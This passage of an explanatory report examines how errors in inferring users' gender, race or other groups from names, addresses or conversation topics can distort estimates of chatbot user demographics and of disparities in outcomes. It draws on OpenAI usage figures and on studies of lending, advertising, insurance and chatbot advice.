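| January 2024 | 37% of users with classifiable names had feminine ones |
| July 2025 | 52% of users with classifiable names had feminine ones |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over half of users with classifiable names had feminine ones |
| June 2026 | Users with feminine names accounted for most usage |

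The first row comes from the Harvard Gazette (2025), and the others come from OpenAI's announcements. The two 2026 announcements describe the feminine share only as a majority.

Chatterji and colleagues took their name data from the World Gender Name Dictionary, which covers names from many countries, and from popular baby names in US Social Security records. In the data dictionary published with its Signals statistics, OpenAI classifies a name as masculine or feminine only if more than 95% of people with that name have that gender.

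With such a strict rule, wrong labels are probably a minor problem. If the reference data cover equal numbers of women and men, and each accepted name gives the right gender for exactly 95% of the people who have it, a chatbot whose users were 20% women would appear to have 23% women (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80). If half the users were women, the errors would cancel. Nicknames and invented account names could add more errors, but the users OpenAI leaves out affect the estimate more.

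### Users without a classifiable name

In its June 2026 comparison, OpenAI leaves out users without a classifiable name. It also omits countries where at least half of active users have names it can't classify, so a country can be included even if nearly half of its users are missing from the estimate.

OpenAI doesn't publish the share of users it leaves out. If u is that share and s is the feminine share among the classified names, the true share of women must lie between (1 − u) × s, if none of the unclassified users are women, and (1 − u) × s + u, if all of them are. This takes every classified name to be right. For the 52% from July 2025, the limits are:

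| Assumed share unclassified | Lowest possible share of women | Highest possible share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 57% |
| 30% | 36% | 66% |
| 50% | 26% | 76% |

Assuming that 30% of users are unclassified isn't extreme. Mislove and colleagues couldn't classify 35.8% of their US Twitter users, and name lists tend to cover American names better than most others. The claim that most users are women would hold in the worst case only if fewer than 4% of users were unclassified.

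The worst case is unlikely because it requires every unclassified user to be a man, but a much smaller imbalance would be enough to reverse the majority. If 30% of users were unclassified and women made up 29% of that group, women would be 45% of all users. Women could also appear to be the majority when they aren't if their names were slightly easier to classify than men's. If 76% of women and 70% of men had a classifiable name, a chatbot with equal numbers of each would appear to have 52% women.

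The evidence that the share of women has risen since January 2024 is stronger than the evidence that women are a majority. With 30% of users unclassified, the limits on women's share in January 2024 are 26% and 56%. This range overlaps with the one for July 2025, so the limits alone don't prove a rise. But for the true share to have been 45% on both dates, women would have had to make up 64% of unclassified users in January 2024 and only 29% in July 2025. It is hard to see why the mix of users with unclassifiable names would have shifted so far in the opposite direction to everyone else's.

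Press coverage often drops these qualifications. The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT* used the majority of feminine names to claim that nearly half a billion women regularly use ChatGPT. With a billion users and 30% of names unclassified, the number could be between about 360 million and 660 million, depending on how many of the users with unclassified names are women.

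### Users, accounts and messages

Shares of users, accounts and messages are three different quantities, and OpenAI doesn't always distinguish them in its publications. The 2025 figures count each weekly active user once, which in practice means each account. The Signals data give the share of messages, which is the number of messages from accounts with masculine names divided by the number from accounts with masculine or feminine names. On its Signals page, updated in October 2026, OpenAI nevertheless describes the result as an estimate of "how many people" with each kind of name use ChatGPT.

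A group can send most of the messages and still be a minority of users. If women send 52% of the messages and the average woman sends 20% more messages than the average man, women make up 47% of users. If the average woman instead sends 20% fewer, women make up 58%.

When people share accounts, a count of accounts misses some of the users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 accounts in women's names and 100 in men's names, and 20 of the men share theirs with their wives. Women make up half of the account holders but 120 of the 220 people who use the chatbot, or about 55%. A count of accounts can also include the same person twice, if they have separate accounts for work and home.

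A user mix calculated from messages mostly reflects heavy users. In the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, a quarter of the donors had 15 conversations or fewer and another quarter had at least 193. An auditor needs the mix of people when measuring how many people a chatbot fails, and the mix of messages when counting wrong answers.

The Signals sample also excludes deleted conversations and users who opted out of having their messages used for training, according to OpenAI's description of its methods in early 2026. If women opt out or delete conversations more often than men, the published share will be too low. A larger sample wouldn't correct this. The sample already has 100,000 messages a month, so chance alone should move the global share by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

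OpenAI changed its sampling too. For the 2025 paper, it picked conversations at random and then one message from each, but for Signals it picks messages at random, which gives long conversations more weight. OpenAI notes that this changes some of the reported shares, so an analyst who joins the 2025 figures to the Signals series could mistake a change of method for a change in who uses ChatGPT.

### Comparison with self-reports

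Surveys can help check name-based estimates because respondents state their own gender. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, donors reported their gender, and women made up 55% of them in Brazil, 47% in Nigeria, 24% in Pakistan and 23% in India. This fits OpenAI's June 2026 ranking, which placed Brazil among the countries with the most feminine usage and Pakistan among those with the most masculine.

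The agreement only modestly supports OpenAI's method. All the donors came from Clickworker, so the differences between countries may partly reflect who uses that site. The study also can't test the global figure of 52%. Women made up 34% of its donors, but 44% of the donors were Indian. Giving the four countries equal weight would raise women's share to 37%.

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that among scientists who program, women tended to report using AI less than men did. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the overall test, which included nonbinary scientists, was not (p = 0.07). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate, because women could use AI less than men within one profession and still be the majority of ChatGPT's users, most of whom aren't scientists. A better check would be to ask a random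 sample of adults in many countries about their gender and whether they use ChatGPT.

### When a change of countries looks like a change of gender

The global share of women can change even if the share in each country stays the same. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in Brazil, 55% of them women, and a million in India, 23% of them women, the same shares as among the donors. Women then make up (55% + 23%) / 2 = 39% of all users. If the number of Brazilian users triples and nothing else changes, the share rises to (3 × 55% + 23%) / 4 = 47%. If the number of Indian users triples instead, it falls to 31%.

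The mix of countries ChatGPT's users come from has changed a lot. OpenAI reported that by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that in the second quarter of 2026, usage rose fastest in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa.

These changes could have raised or lowered the feminine share. Brazil and Colombia have some of the most feminine usage, while Angola, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo have some of the most masculine. Growth can also change which users OpenAI can classify. If a chatbot gains many users in a country whose names are mostly missing from the reference data, the global estimate will hardly reflect them.

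An operator can separate the two effects by calculating the share of women within each country at both dates and averaging these shares with the same country weights. In the example, the weights from the first date give 39% both before and after the Brazilian growth, so the whole apparent rise came from the change in the mix of countries. OpenAI could do the same for the rise from 37% to 52%, using the country it already records for each request, though the result would still describe only users with classifiable names.

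## Measuring disparities between inferred groups

An auditor can estimate each group's share of users exactly and still get the disparity between the groups wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users in group A and 100 in group B, and it succeeds for 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.75, so the chatbot fails the four-fifths rule. But the auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group, and uses a method that mislabels 20 members of each group at random.

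The inferred mix is still 100 to 100, because the errors cancel. But 20 of the 100 users given each label belong to the other group. The success rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% for users labelled A and 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64% for users labelled B. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20 and the ratio is 0.84, so the same chatbot passes.

Every mislabelled user makes the two labelled groups more alike, so errors in opposite directions add up when we compare the groups, even though they cancel when we count each group's members.

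### How random errors shrink a gap

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. With two groups, its size depends on the precision of the labels (the share that are correct). If a is the precision for group A and b is the precision for group B, then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

In the example, both are 0.8, so the auditor measures 60% of the true gap. The formula holds only if the errors are random, meaning the chatbot serves a group's mislabelled members as well as it serves the rest of the group.

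Realistic error rates in inferring gender can hide much of a disparity between women and men. When Zaman and Garimella's language model inferred gender from ChatGPT histories, its precision was 0.76 for women and 0.79 for men. With random errors at those rates, an audit would measure 55% of the true gap, so a 20-point gap would appear to be 11 points.

Attenuation is often worse for small groups. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 users belong to a minority, and a method identifies 90% of them but also mislabels 5% of everyone else as members. The method labels about 95% of users correctly. But it labels 450 minority users and 475 others as members, so its precision for the minority is only 0.49, and the audit measures less than half of the true gap.

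A larger sample doesn't correct the underestimate. With 100 users in each group, the true gap of 20 points is 3.2 times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a disparity. The measured gap of 12 points is only 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. With 1,000 users in each group, the measured gap would be clearly significant but still 12 points.

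With more than two groups, random errors can also widen a gap. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, for example, so a name tool could label them Hispanic. Suppose a chatbot succeeds for 80% of White users, 78% of Hispanic users and 40% of Filipino users, perhaps because it handles Tagalog badly. If a fifth of the users labelled Hispanic are Filipino, that group's measured success rate is about 70%, and the gap between White and Hispanic users looks like about 10 points instead of 2.

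### An advertising audit that misses a real skew

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, studies attenuation in audits of online advertising. The auditor runs two ads, such as a job ad and a neutral one, at the same time for the same audience, and compares the share of Black people among those who saw each. Market prices and the mix of people online affect both ads equally, so a difference points to the platform's algorithm. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor has to infer race before uploading the list of people to target.

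BISG, which predicts race from surname and address, was run on 100,000 North Carolina voters with a cut-off of 0.5 to get realistic error rates. Only half of the voters it labelled Black were Black, and 47% were White. Of those it labelled White, 14% were Black. An auditor who used these labels to build an audience meant to be half Black and half White would get about twice as many White people as Black people.

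They then simulated an algorithm that showed the job ad to Black users 13% less often than the neutral ad, and to everyone else 13% more often. The audience had 30,000 people.

| | True race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of people who saw the job ad | 43% | 48% |
| Black share of people who saw the neutral ad | 50% | 50% |
| Measured skew | 7 points | 2 points |
| Test statistic (significant above 1.64) | 4.07 | 1.39 |

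An auditor using inferred race would therefore miss a skew that is easy to detect with true race. With an audience of 10,000, the auditor would miss any skew between 9% and 27% because of the inferred labels. Raising the BISG cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 made the labels more precise and narrowed this range to 9–13%.

Imana and colleagues proved that, in their model, inference errors can hide skews but not exaggerate them, though they had expected both. The proof assumes that the algorithm acts on true race, so a Black user whom BISG labels White gets the same treatment as any other Black user. They note that a real platform probably relies on learned proxies for race instead. If those proxies resemble the ones BISG uses, the errors are no longer random.

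### When the errors are linked to the outcome

Studies of lending had found that BISG often exaggerated racial gaps. Randomly misclassifying people between two groups can't explain this. The exaggeration mattered because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan lender. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) worked out how the exaggeration arises.

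Their simplest example has two neighbourhoods. The high-income one has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves all of them. The low-income one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B, and the lender rejects all of them. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points.

An auditor who knows only the addresses and uses a cut-off of 0.5 labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the low-income one as group B. The measured approval rates are 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points. If the same number of labelling errors had been random, the measured gap would have been 16 points.

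The errors aren't random here because address affects both the inferred group and whether someone gets a loan. Every member of B who got a loan lives in the high-income neighbourhood, so the auditor counts all of their loans as loans to A.

Chen and colleagues call the auditor's method a thresholded estimator. It applies a threshold rule, then averages the outcomes of everyone with the same label. They derive its error for each group, and their formula simplifies to

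measured rate − true rate = (1 − precision) × D₁ − (1 − recall) × D₂.

D₁ is the success rate of people wrongly labelled as members minus that of correctly labelled members. D₂ is the success rate of members whom the method missed, including those it left unclassified, minus that of correctly labelled members. In the lending example, precision and recall are both 0.7. For group A, D₁ is zero because the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood. D₂ is −100 points because the lender rejects all the members of A whom the auditor missed. The error is therefore 0.3 × 100 = 30 points, so A's estimated approval rate is 100% when its true rate is 70%.

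The formula also shows why a strict cut-off can help one audit and harm another. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision but lowers recall. Lower recall does no harm in the advertising simulation, where D₂ is zero, but in lending D₂ can be large, and a strict cut-off gives it more weight.

Chen and colleagues checked this on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's race. They inferred race only from the racial mix of the applicant's census tract. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants, and the overstatement tended to grow with the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who remained lived in mostly Black or mostly Hispanic tracts, where lenders approved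 them less often than elsewhere.

Something similar could happen in a chatbot audit. Suppose the users with the most distinctive Vietnamese names are also the most likely to write in Vietnamese, and the chatbot is worse in Vietnamese than in English. A strict cut-off would keep these users and drop Vietnamese Americans with names like Lee, so the chatbot would appear to serve Vietnamese users worse than it does.

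A low cut-off gave smaller errors on the mortgage data, but only because two opposite errors partly cancelled, so it isn't reliably better. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the thresholded estimator overstated the gap at some cut-offs and understated it at others.

### Counting each person in several groups

Chen and colleagues proposed a weighted estimator, which doesn't assign labels. It counts each person in every group in proportion to the predicted probabilities. If pᵢ(u) is the probability that person i belongs to group u, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimated success rate for the group is

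Σ pᵢ(u) × yᵢ / Σ pᵢ(u).

In the lending example, each resident of the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. The estimated approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, which exactly match the true rates.

The weighted estimator isn't always right, but its error has only one source. In a large sample,

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u).

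Z is the proxy, such as the neighbourhood, and Y is the outcome. 1(A = u) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and P(A = u) is the group's share of the population. The covariance measures whether members of the group do better than other people with the same proxy value, and E averages it over the proxy's values.

Within one neighbourhood, the covariance is p × (1 − p) × d, where p is the group's share of the residents and d is the group's success rate minus its neighbours' success rate. If the group's members do as well as their neighbours everywhere, d is zero and the estimate is correct. If they do better, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low, because the method counts some of their successes as their neighbours'. The error is largest in evenly mixed neighbourhoods and disappears where everyone belongs to the same group.

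The table shows how differences within neighbourhoods affect both estimators. All four rows use the same two neighbourhoods, and the first two are examples from Chen and colleagues. A positive gap means the lender approves A more often.

| High-income approval (A / B) | Low-income approval (A / B) | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
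| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| 60% / 90% | 20% / 50% | −14 | 28 | 11 |

In the third row, the weighted estimate is too low and the thresholded estimate is too high. The mortgage data showed the same pattern for Black and Hispanic applicants. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so the weighted estimator understated the gaps.

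The true gap does not always lie between the two estimates. In the second row both are too high, and in the fourth both have the wrong sign. In the fourth row, the lender approves B more often than A overall, but B's members are concentrated in the neighbourhood with low approval rates, so an auditor who didn't know applicants' true groups would conclude that the lender favours A.

### Regressions with inferred race

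Regulators often use regression instead of comparing averages, because it can adjust for legitimate differences between groups. For example, Colorado's draft rules would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race and then estimate its effect on underwriting decisions and prices, adjusting for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy.

Xin and colleagues show that a regression on inferred race mixes the groups' true effects. If n(k→j) is the number of people from group k whom the method labels j, n(j) is the total number labelled j, and β(k) is the true effect for group k, the expected effect for the people labelled j is

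Σ n(k→j) × β(k) / n(j),

where the sum runs over all groups. This is the same averaging as in the opening example, extended to any number of groups. They also prove that the overall variation between groups must shrink, or at least not grow, if errors between each pair of groups balance, so that as many White people get the label "Black" as the reverse.

They tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They collected average monthly car insurance premiums from an insurance website, for a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, and assigned each voter the premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. Any racial gap in these premiums therefore comes from differences in ZIP code, age or gender.

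They then labelled each voter using BIFSG, the extension of BISG that adds first names. The labels were correct for 86% of the voters labelled White and 74% of those labelled Black. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than White voters.

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
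| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The confusion matrix explains the $1.71 gap between the labelled groups. If each voter is assigned the average for their true group, the voters labelled Black average only $2.08 above the true White average, because 82,036 of them were White. The voters labelled White average $0.37 above the true White average, because 140,072 of them were Black and some belonged to other groups. The difference is $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

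But the regression on inferred race gave $3.42 for Black voters, 29% more than the true gap. Mixing pulled the estimate down, but errors linked to location pushed it up by more. BIFSG tended to assign too many people to whichever group was common in their ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters above the number expected from the statewide share, its count of Black voters shifted upwards by about 22. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but its totals fit only this reading.) Black voters in these ZIP codes also had higher premiums than Black voters elsewhere, so the people labelled Black came too often from areas with high premiums.

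The problem remained after adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gap for Black voters was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with inferred race. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted gaps with inferred race were within about 5% of those with self-reported race. An auditor with only the inferred labels couldn't have known which of these results to trust.

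This is a hard test for a method that uses addresses, because the ZIP code also largely determines the premium. A chatbot's success rate probably depends much less on a user's ZIP code. It may depend more on language or topic, so an auditor who infers groups from those could face the same problem.

### What an analyst loses by replacing probabilities with labels

Xin and colleagues labelled each voter with their most likely group. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) studies how this step affects a regression and its reported confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

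An analyst can put the probabilities themselves into the regression instead of assigning labels. The estimated effect is then how much the outcome changes as the probability of belonging to a group goes from 0 to 1. Kurbucz shows that this gives the true gap under two main conditions. First, the probabilities must be accurate among people with the same control variables, such as age or precinct. Second, among people with the same true group and control variables, the average outcome must not vary with the probability. A related assumption is that the gap is the same whatever a person's control variables.

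In a simulation that met these conditions, Kurbucz generated 8,000 people in four groups and repeated the analysis 400 times, discarding different amounts of the information in the probabilities. The results are for the difference between groups that was hardest to estimate.

| What the analyst keeps | Average standard error | Intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|
| All the probabilities | 0.041 | 95% |
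| Probabilities rounded to steps of 0.2 | 0.038 | 91% |
| The two likeliest groups | 0.034 | 68% |
| A label if its probability passes 0.6 | 0.033 | 53% |
| The likeliest group | 0.025 | 1% |

Labelling each person with their most likely group makes the results less accurate, even though they look more precise. The interval from these labels was 39% narrower than the interval from the full probabilities, but it was centred on the wrong value and almost never contained the true one.

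If ν is the bias divided by the standard error, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value is approximately

Φ(1.96 − ν) − Φ(−1.96 − ν),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the opening example, the bias is 8 points. With 100 users in each labelled group, the standard error is 6.4 points, so about 76% of the intervals contain the true gap. With 1,000 users in each, the standard error is 2 points and only about 2% do. An operator with millions of users would get a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

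Kurbucz also tested the method on 464,700 registered voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The outcome was how many November general elections each person had voted in from 2016 to 2024. Kurbucz inferred race from surnames, using national Census probabilities, and compared voters within the same precinct. The table gives each group's turnout gap relative to White voters, in standard deviations.

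| Group | Self-reported race | Surname probabilities | Likeliest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

The labels understated the Hispanic and Asian gaps by about a fifth, while the probabilities came close to the true values. Neither method measured the small gap for Black voters well. The probabilities missed most of it, perhaps because national surname data don't quite match one county's population.

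Surnames suit this test because they add little information about turnout once a person's race and precinct are known. The results were much worse in Kurbucz's audit of racial gaps in high incomes, which used census data for 30,162 people. Its model predicted race from occupation and other features that affect income directly. For the combination of racial differences that was hardest to estimate, the estimate was −0.58 with the predicted probabilities and −0.08 with recorded race. Keeping the probabilities therefore doesn't help if the proxy directly affects the outcome.

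### When the measured gap is too small or too large

Studies of real services have found that using inferred race can overstate or understate disparities. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies by Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018), in which BISG tended to overstate racial gaps. They also cite a 2024 study of loan approvals by Greenwald and colleagues, which used images to establish race and found that BISG understated the gap. According to Imana and colleagues, a study of Uber users by Rieke and co-authors found that inferred race overstated some disparities and understated others, but could still help show their direction.

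The direction of the error depends on whether the outcome follows people's true group or the proxy. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women, and the auditor infers gender from two lists of first names. Women make up 90% of the users with list A names and 10% of those with list B names, and the two lists cover equal numbers of users. The table compares two versions of this chatbot:

| What determines success | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted | Regression on probabilities |
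|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: 60% for women, 80% for men | 20 | 16 | 13 | 20 |
| Name: 60% for list A, 80% for list B | 16 | 20 | 16 | 25 |

If success depends only on gender, labels understate the gap and the weighted estimator understates it even more. This could happen if women, whatever their names, ask more questions about a subject the chatbot handles badly. If success depends only on the name, labels overstate the gap and the weighted estimator is correct. This could happen if the chatbot sees the account name and gives simpler answers to users with feminine names. No single method is right in both cases, even with perfectly accurate probabilities.

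An operator can often tell which case is closer to its own, because it knows whether the account name reaches the model. If it doesn't, the name can't directly affect the chatbot's responses. But names also vary with age, ethnicity and country, so women with list A names may still get different results from women with list B names.

An auditor without self-reported groups can compare the three estimates to see how much the result depends on the method. Agreement between them is only weak evidence that they are right, since in the lending example two estimators both gave the wrong sign. Bounding the true gap or correcting the estimators requires further assumptions or data.

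### Using inferred groups to correct a ranking

Some companies use group labels to change results as well as to measure them, so labeling errors can affect who gets an opportunity. The fair-ranking algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues ran with inferred groups came from LinkedIn, which had used it in its search tool for recruiters. The algorithm makes each group's share of the top results match its share of all candidates.

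In one test, Ghosh and colleagues ran the algorithm on a ranking of 3,251 chess players by their World Chess Federation rating. The federation's website gave the players' gender, and crowdworkers judged their race from photos. The researchers ran the algorithm with these groups, then with groups inferred by four different methods. All four methods gave much less fair rankings than the first run. One of them, which inferred race with a neural network and gender with Genderize.io, made the ranking less fair than it was before correction. In simulations, inaccurate inference also sometimes made the corrected ranking less fair than the original.

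For example, suppose 30% of candidates are women, so the algorithm puts three people labelled "woman" in the top ten. If one of them is a mislabelled man, and everyone labelled "man" in the top ten is a man, the top ten has only two women.

Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred groups in fair-ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues similarly report that correcting a model's predictions with an estimated group generally does not make them fair.

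A company that checked the corrected ranking with the same labels wouldn't notice the problem. It would count three "women" in the top ten and report that the disparity was gone.

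## When the same conversation determines both the inferred group and the answer

In the lending example, the address influenced both the inferred group and the loan decision, so the labelling errors were linked to the outcome. The same problem can arise in a chatbot audit if the auditor infers a user's gender from their messages and then grades the chatbot's answers to those messages. The topic affects the inferred gender, because language models tend to assume that technical questions come from men. It also affects how hard the question is to answer well. Fluency and writing style can also affect both the inferred gender and the difficulty of answering well.

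### A chatbot with technical and non-technical users

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men use a chatbot. Of these, 300 women and 700 men have technical chats, and everyone else talks about other things. An auditor labels everyone with technical chats a man and everyone else a woman. This is a more extreme version of the method that Zaman and Garimella tested, but their model did label nearly half of the women as men.

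The method labels 1,000 users as women and 1,000 as men, so its estimate of the user mix is exactly right. But 300 of the users with each label belong to the other group.

In the first version of the example, the chatbot succeeds in 90% of technical chats and 70% of other chats, whether a man or a woman is asking. The success rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76% for women and 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84% for men, so the true gap is 8 points. But the users labelled "man" are the technical users, and those labelled "woman" are everyone else, so the auditor measures a gap of 90% − 70% = 20 points.

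In the second version, the chatbot succeeds for only 60% of the women with technical chats, and nothing else changes. Women's overall success rate falls to 67%, and the true gap grows to 17 points. The users labelled "man" are 300 women, whose success rate is now 60%, and 700 men, whose success rate is 90%. Their average is 81%, so the measured gap shrinks to 11 points.

| | Same success rates for women and men | Women do worse in technical chats |
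|---|---|---|
| Women's success rate | 76% | 67% |
| Men's success rate | 84% | 84% |
| True gap | 8 points | 17 points |
| Gap measured with labels | 20 points | 11 points |
| Gap measured with the weighted estimator | 8 points | 4 points |
| True gap within technical chats | 0 points | 30 points |

If an update turned the first chatbot into the second, the true gap would more than double but the measured gap would nearly halve, so the auditor would report that the update had made the chatbot fairer.

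The weighted estimator would count each technical user as 0.3 of a woman and each non-technical user as 0.7 of a woman. It gets the first gap exactly right but estimates the second as only 4 points when it is 17. It works only if women and men with the same kind of chat do equally well, which is the covariance condition from the lending example.

The auditor can't find the 30-point gap within technical chats, because everyone there has the label "man". Adjusting for topic in a regression doesn't help either, since the topic and the label are the same variable.

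A less extreme method would label some technical chats "woman", so the two groups could be compared. Suppose it correctly labels 60 of the 300 women with technical chats and all 700 men. The success rate in technical chats is then 60% for users labelled "woman" and 82% for users labelled "man", a gap of 22 points instead of the true 30. But with only 60 women, this estimate has a standard error of over 6 points. It also assumes that the 60 women are typical of all women with technical chats. They may not be, because the model may have labelled them correctly only when they also mentioned something it associates with women.

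Even with perfect labels, the auditor would have to decide whether to adjust for topic. In the first version of the example, the adjusted gap is zero, because the chatbot serves women and men equally well within each topic. But it still fails women more often overall, which is the kind of pattern a disparate-impact audit looks for. It therefore makes sense to report both the overall gap and the adjusted gap, which shows how much of the difference remains within topics.

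Fluency can cause the same problem when the auditor infers nationality. Suppose a chatbot succeeds for 85% of users who write fluent English and 65% of those who don't. All of its American users and half of its Pakistani users are fluent, so the true success rates are 85% for Americans and 75% for Pakistanis. If the method labels every fluent writer American and everyone else Pakistani, the users it labels Pakistani have a success rate of 65%, and the measured gap is 20 points instead of 10.

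An auditor could try to avoid this problem by inferring the group from one set of a user's conversations and grading the answers in another. This would remove errors caused by one unusual chat, such as one where a user asks about code for a friend. But people who ask technical questions in one chat probably ask them in others, so much of the link between the inferred group and the answers would remain.

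### How much a single conversation reveals

The example assumes that the topic strongly affects both the label and the answer. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) studied both effects using real conversations from people who had reported their own demographics.

The conversations came from two datasets. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, from participants in 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations from 1,220 people in India and the United States. Participants started about three quarters of these conversations with an opening message they were given.

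Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a frontier open model, one PRISM conversation at a time and asked it to infer the user's group for each of seven attributes. They compared its answers with a baseline that always guesses the largest group. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which is roughly the percentage of correct labels.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
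| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple guess only on gender and English proficiency. It labelled too many people as men and native speakers, and it never labelled anyone as 55 or older. It also refused to label about 530 conversations, mostly on controversial topics, so an audit based on its labels would leave out many of the users who discuss such topics.

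This test was harder than Zaman and Garimella's because PRISM conversations average only 3.4 turns, while their model read months of messages per person. The results therefore apply more to short, isolated chats, such as those from users who aren't logged in, than to full account histories. Kimi might also have done better with its reasoning mode on, which the researchers turned off to save money.

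A model's internal activations could also contain information about a user's group even if the model can't name the group when asked. To check this, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In some of the later layers, the classifiers did better than guessing for nearly every attribute. But their best scores were only around 70 out of 100, even when they chose between just two equally large groups.

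### How the conversation changes the advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues then added a new question to the end of each conversation and recorded how the model answered. They used 50 questions in each of five areas: salaries, medical care, legal rights, government benefits and politics. For example, one question described a job offer and asked what starting salary to request. Every conversation got the same questions, so any difference in the answers came from the earlier messages.

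The tests covered three open models: Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.6 27B. More than half of the comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference, but the differences were small. Where the salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and was at most $883. In the other four areas, the average gap was between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, and the largest was 4.9 points, or about two questions in 50.

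Individual conversations affected the answers much more than group membership did. Between two conversations, the average recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000, and the share of "yes" answers in an area by up to 50 percentage points.

Topic was generally the best predictor of these differences in regressions that also included the user's demographics and features such as sentiment, politeness and readability. For the Community Alignment conversations, the regression explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. But in the regression for Qwen's salary advice on PRISM, the largest topic effect was only slightly larger than the largest demographic one.

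Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The gap between the advice two users got was $173 to $194 smaller when they had discussed the same topic, while being in the same group changed it by only $4 to $25. Most of the gap remained even when both topic and group matched. This may be because PRISM has only 22 topic categories, so two conversations in the same category can still be quite different.

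Conversation topics also differed between groups, so topic partly acted as a proxy for demographics. Younger participants talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. People in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often, and the models were more likely to tell someone to see a doctor after a conversation about pets. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographics by about 15%.

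An audit goes wrong when the same conversation determines both the user's inferred group and the chatbot's answer. For example, a method that treats job hunting as a sign of youth would label older job hunters as young and younger people who discuss other topics as old. Because job hunting lowers the recommended salary, the age gap in recommended salaries would look larger than it is.

An audit of a real chatbot could find larger gaps than the small differences between groups in this experiment. The 8-point gap in the technical-chat example exists because women and men ask different questions, but this experiment gave everyone the same ones. The participants were also paid to chat for research, and their conversations were unrelated to the questions added afterwards.

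The researchers told Llama and Qwen to consider potential biases based on user characteristics and to give unbiased advice. The number of significant group differences fell from 16 to 9 for political questions, but only from 15 to 14 for benefits, and it stayed at 18 for salaries. This limited effect would make sense if the models were reacting mostly to the topic and not to a guess about the user.

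### Why other studies sound more alarming

The added questions came from an earlier study with a much more worrying conclusion, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). That study also added them to PRISM conversations, using Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and found that the models were extremely sensitive to signs of identity. In some areas, the answers differed significantly between women and men, or between Black and White users, on more than half of the questions.

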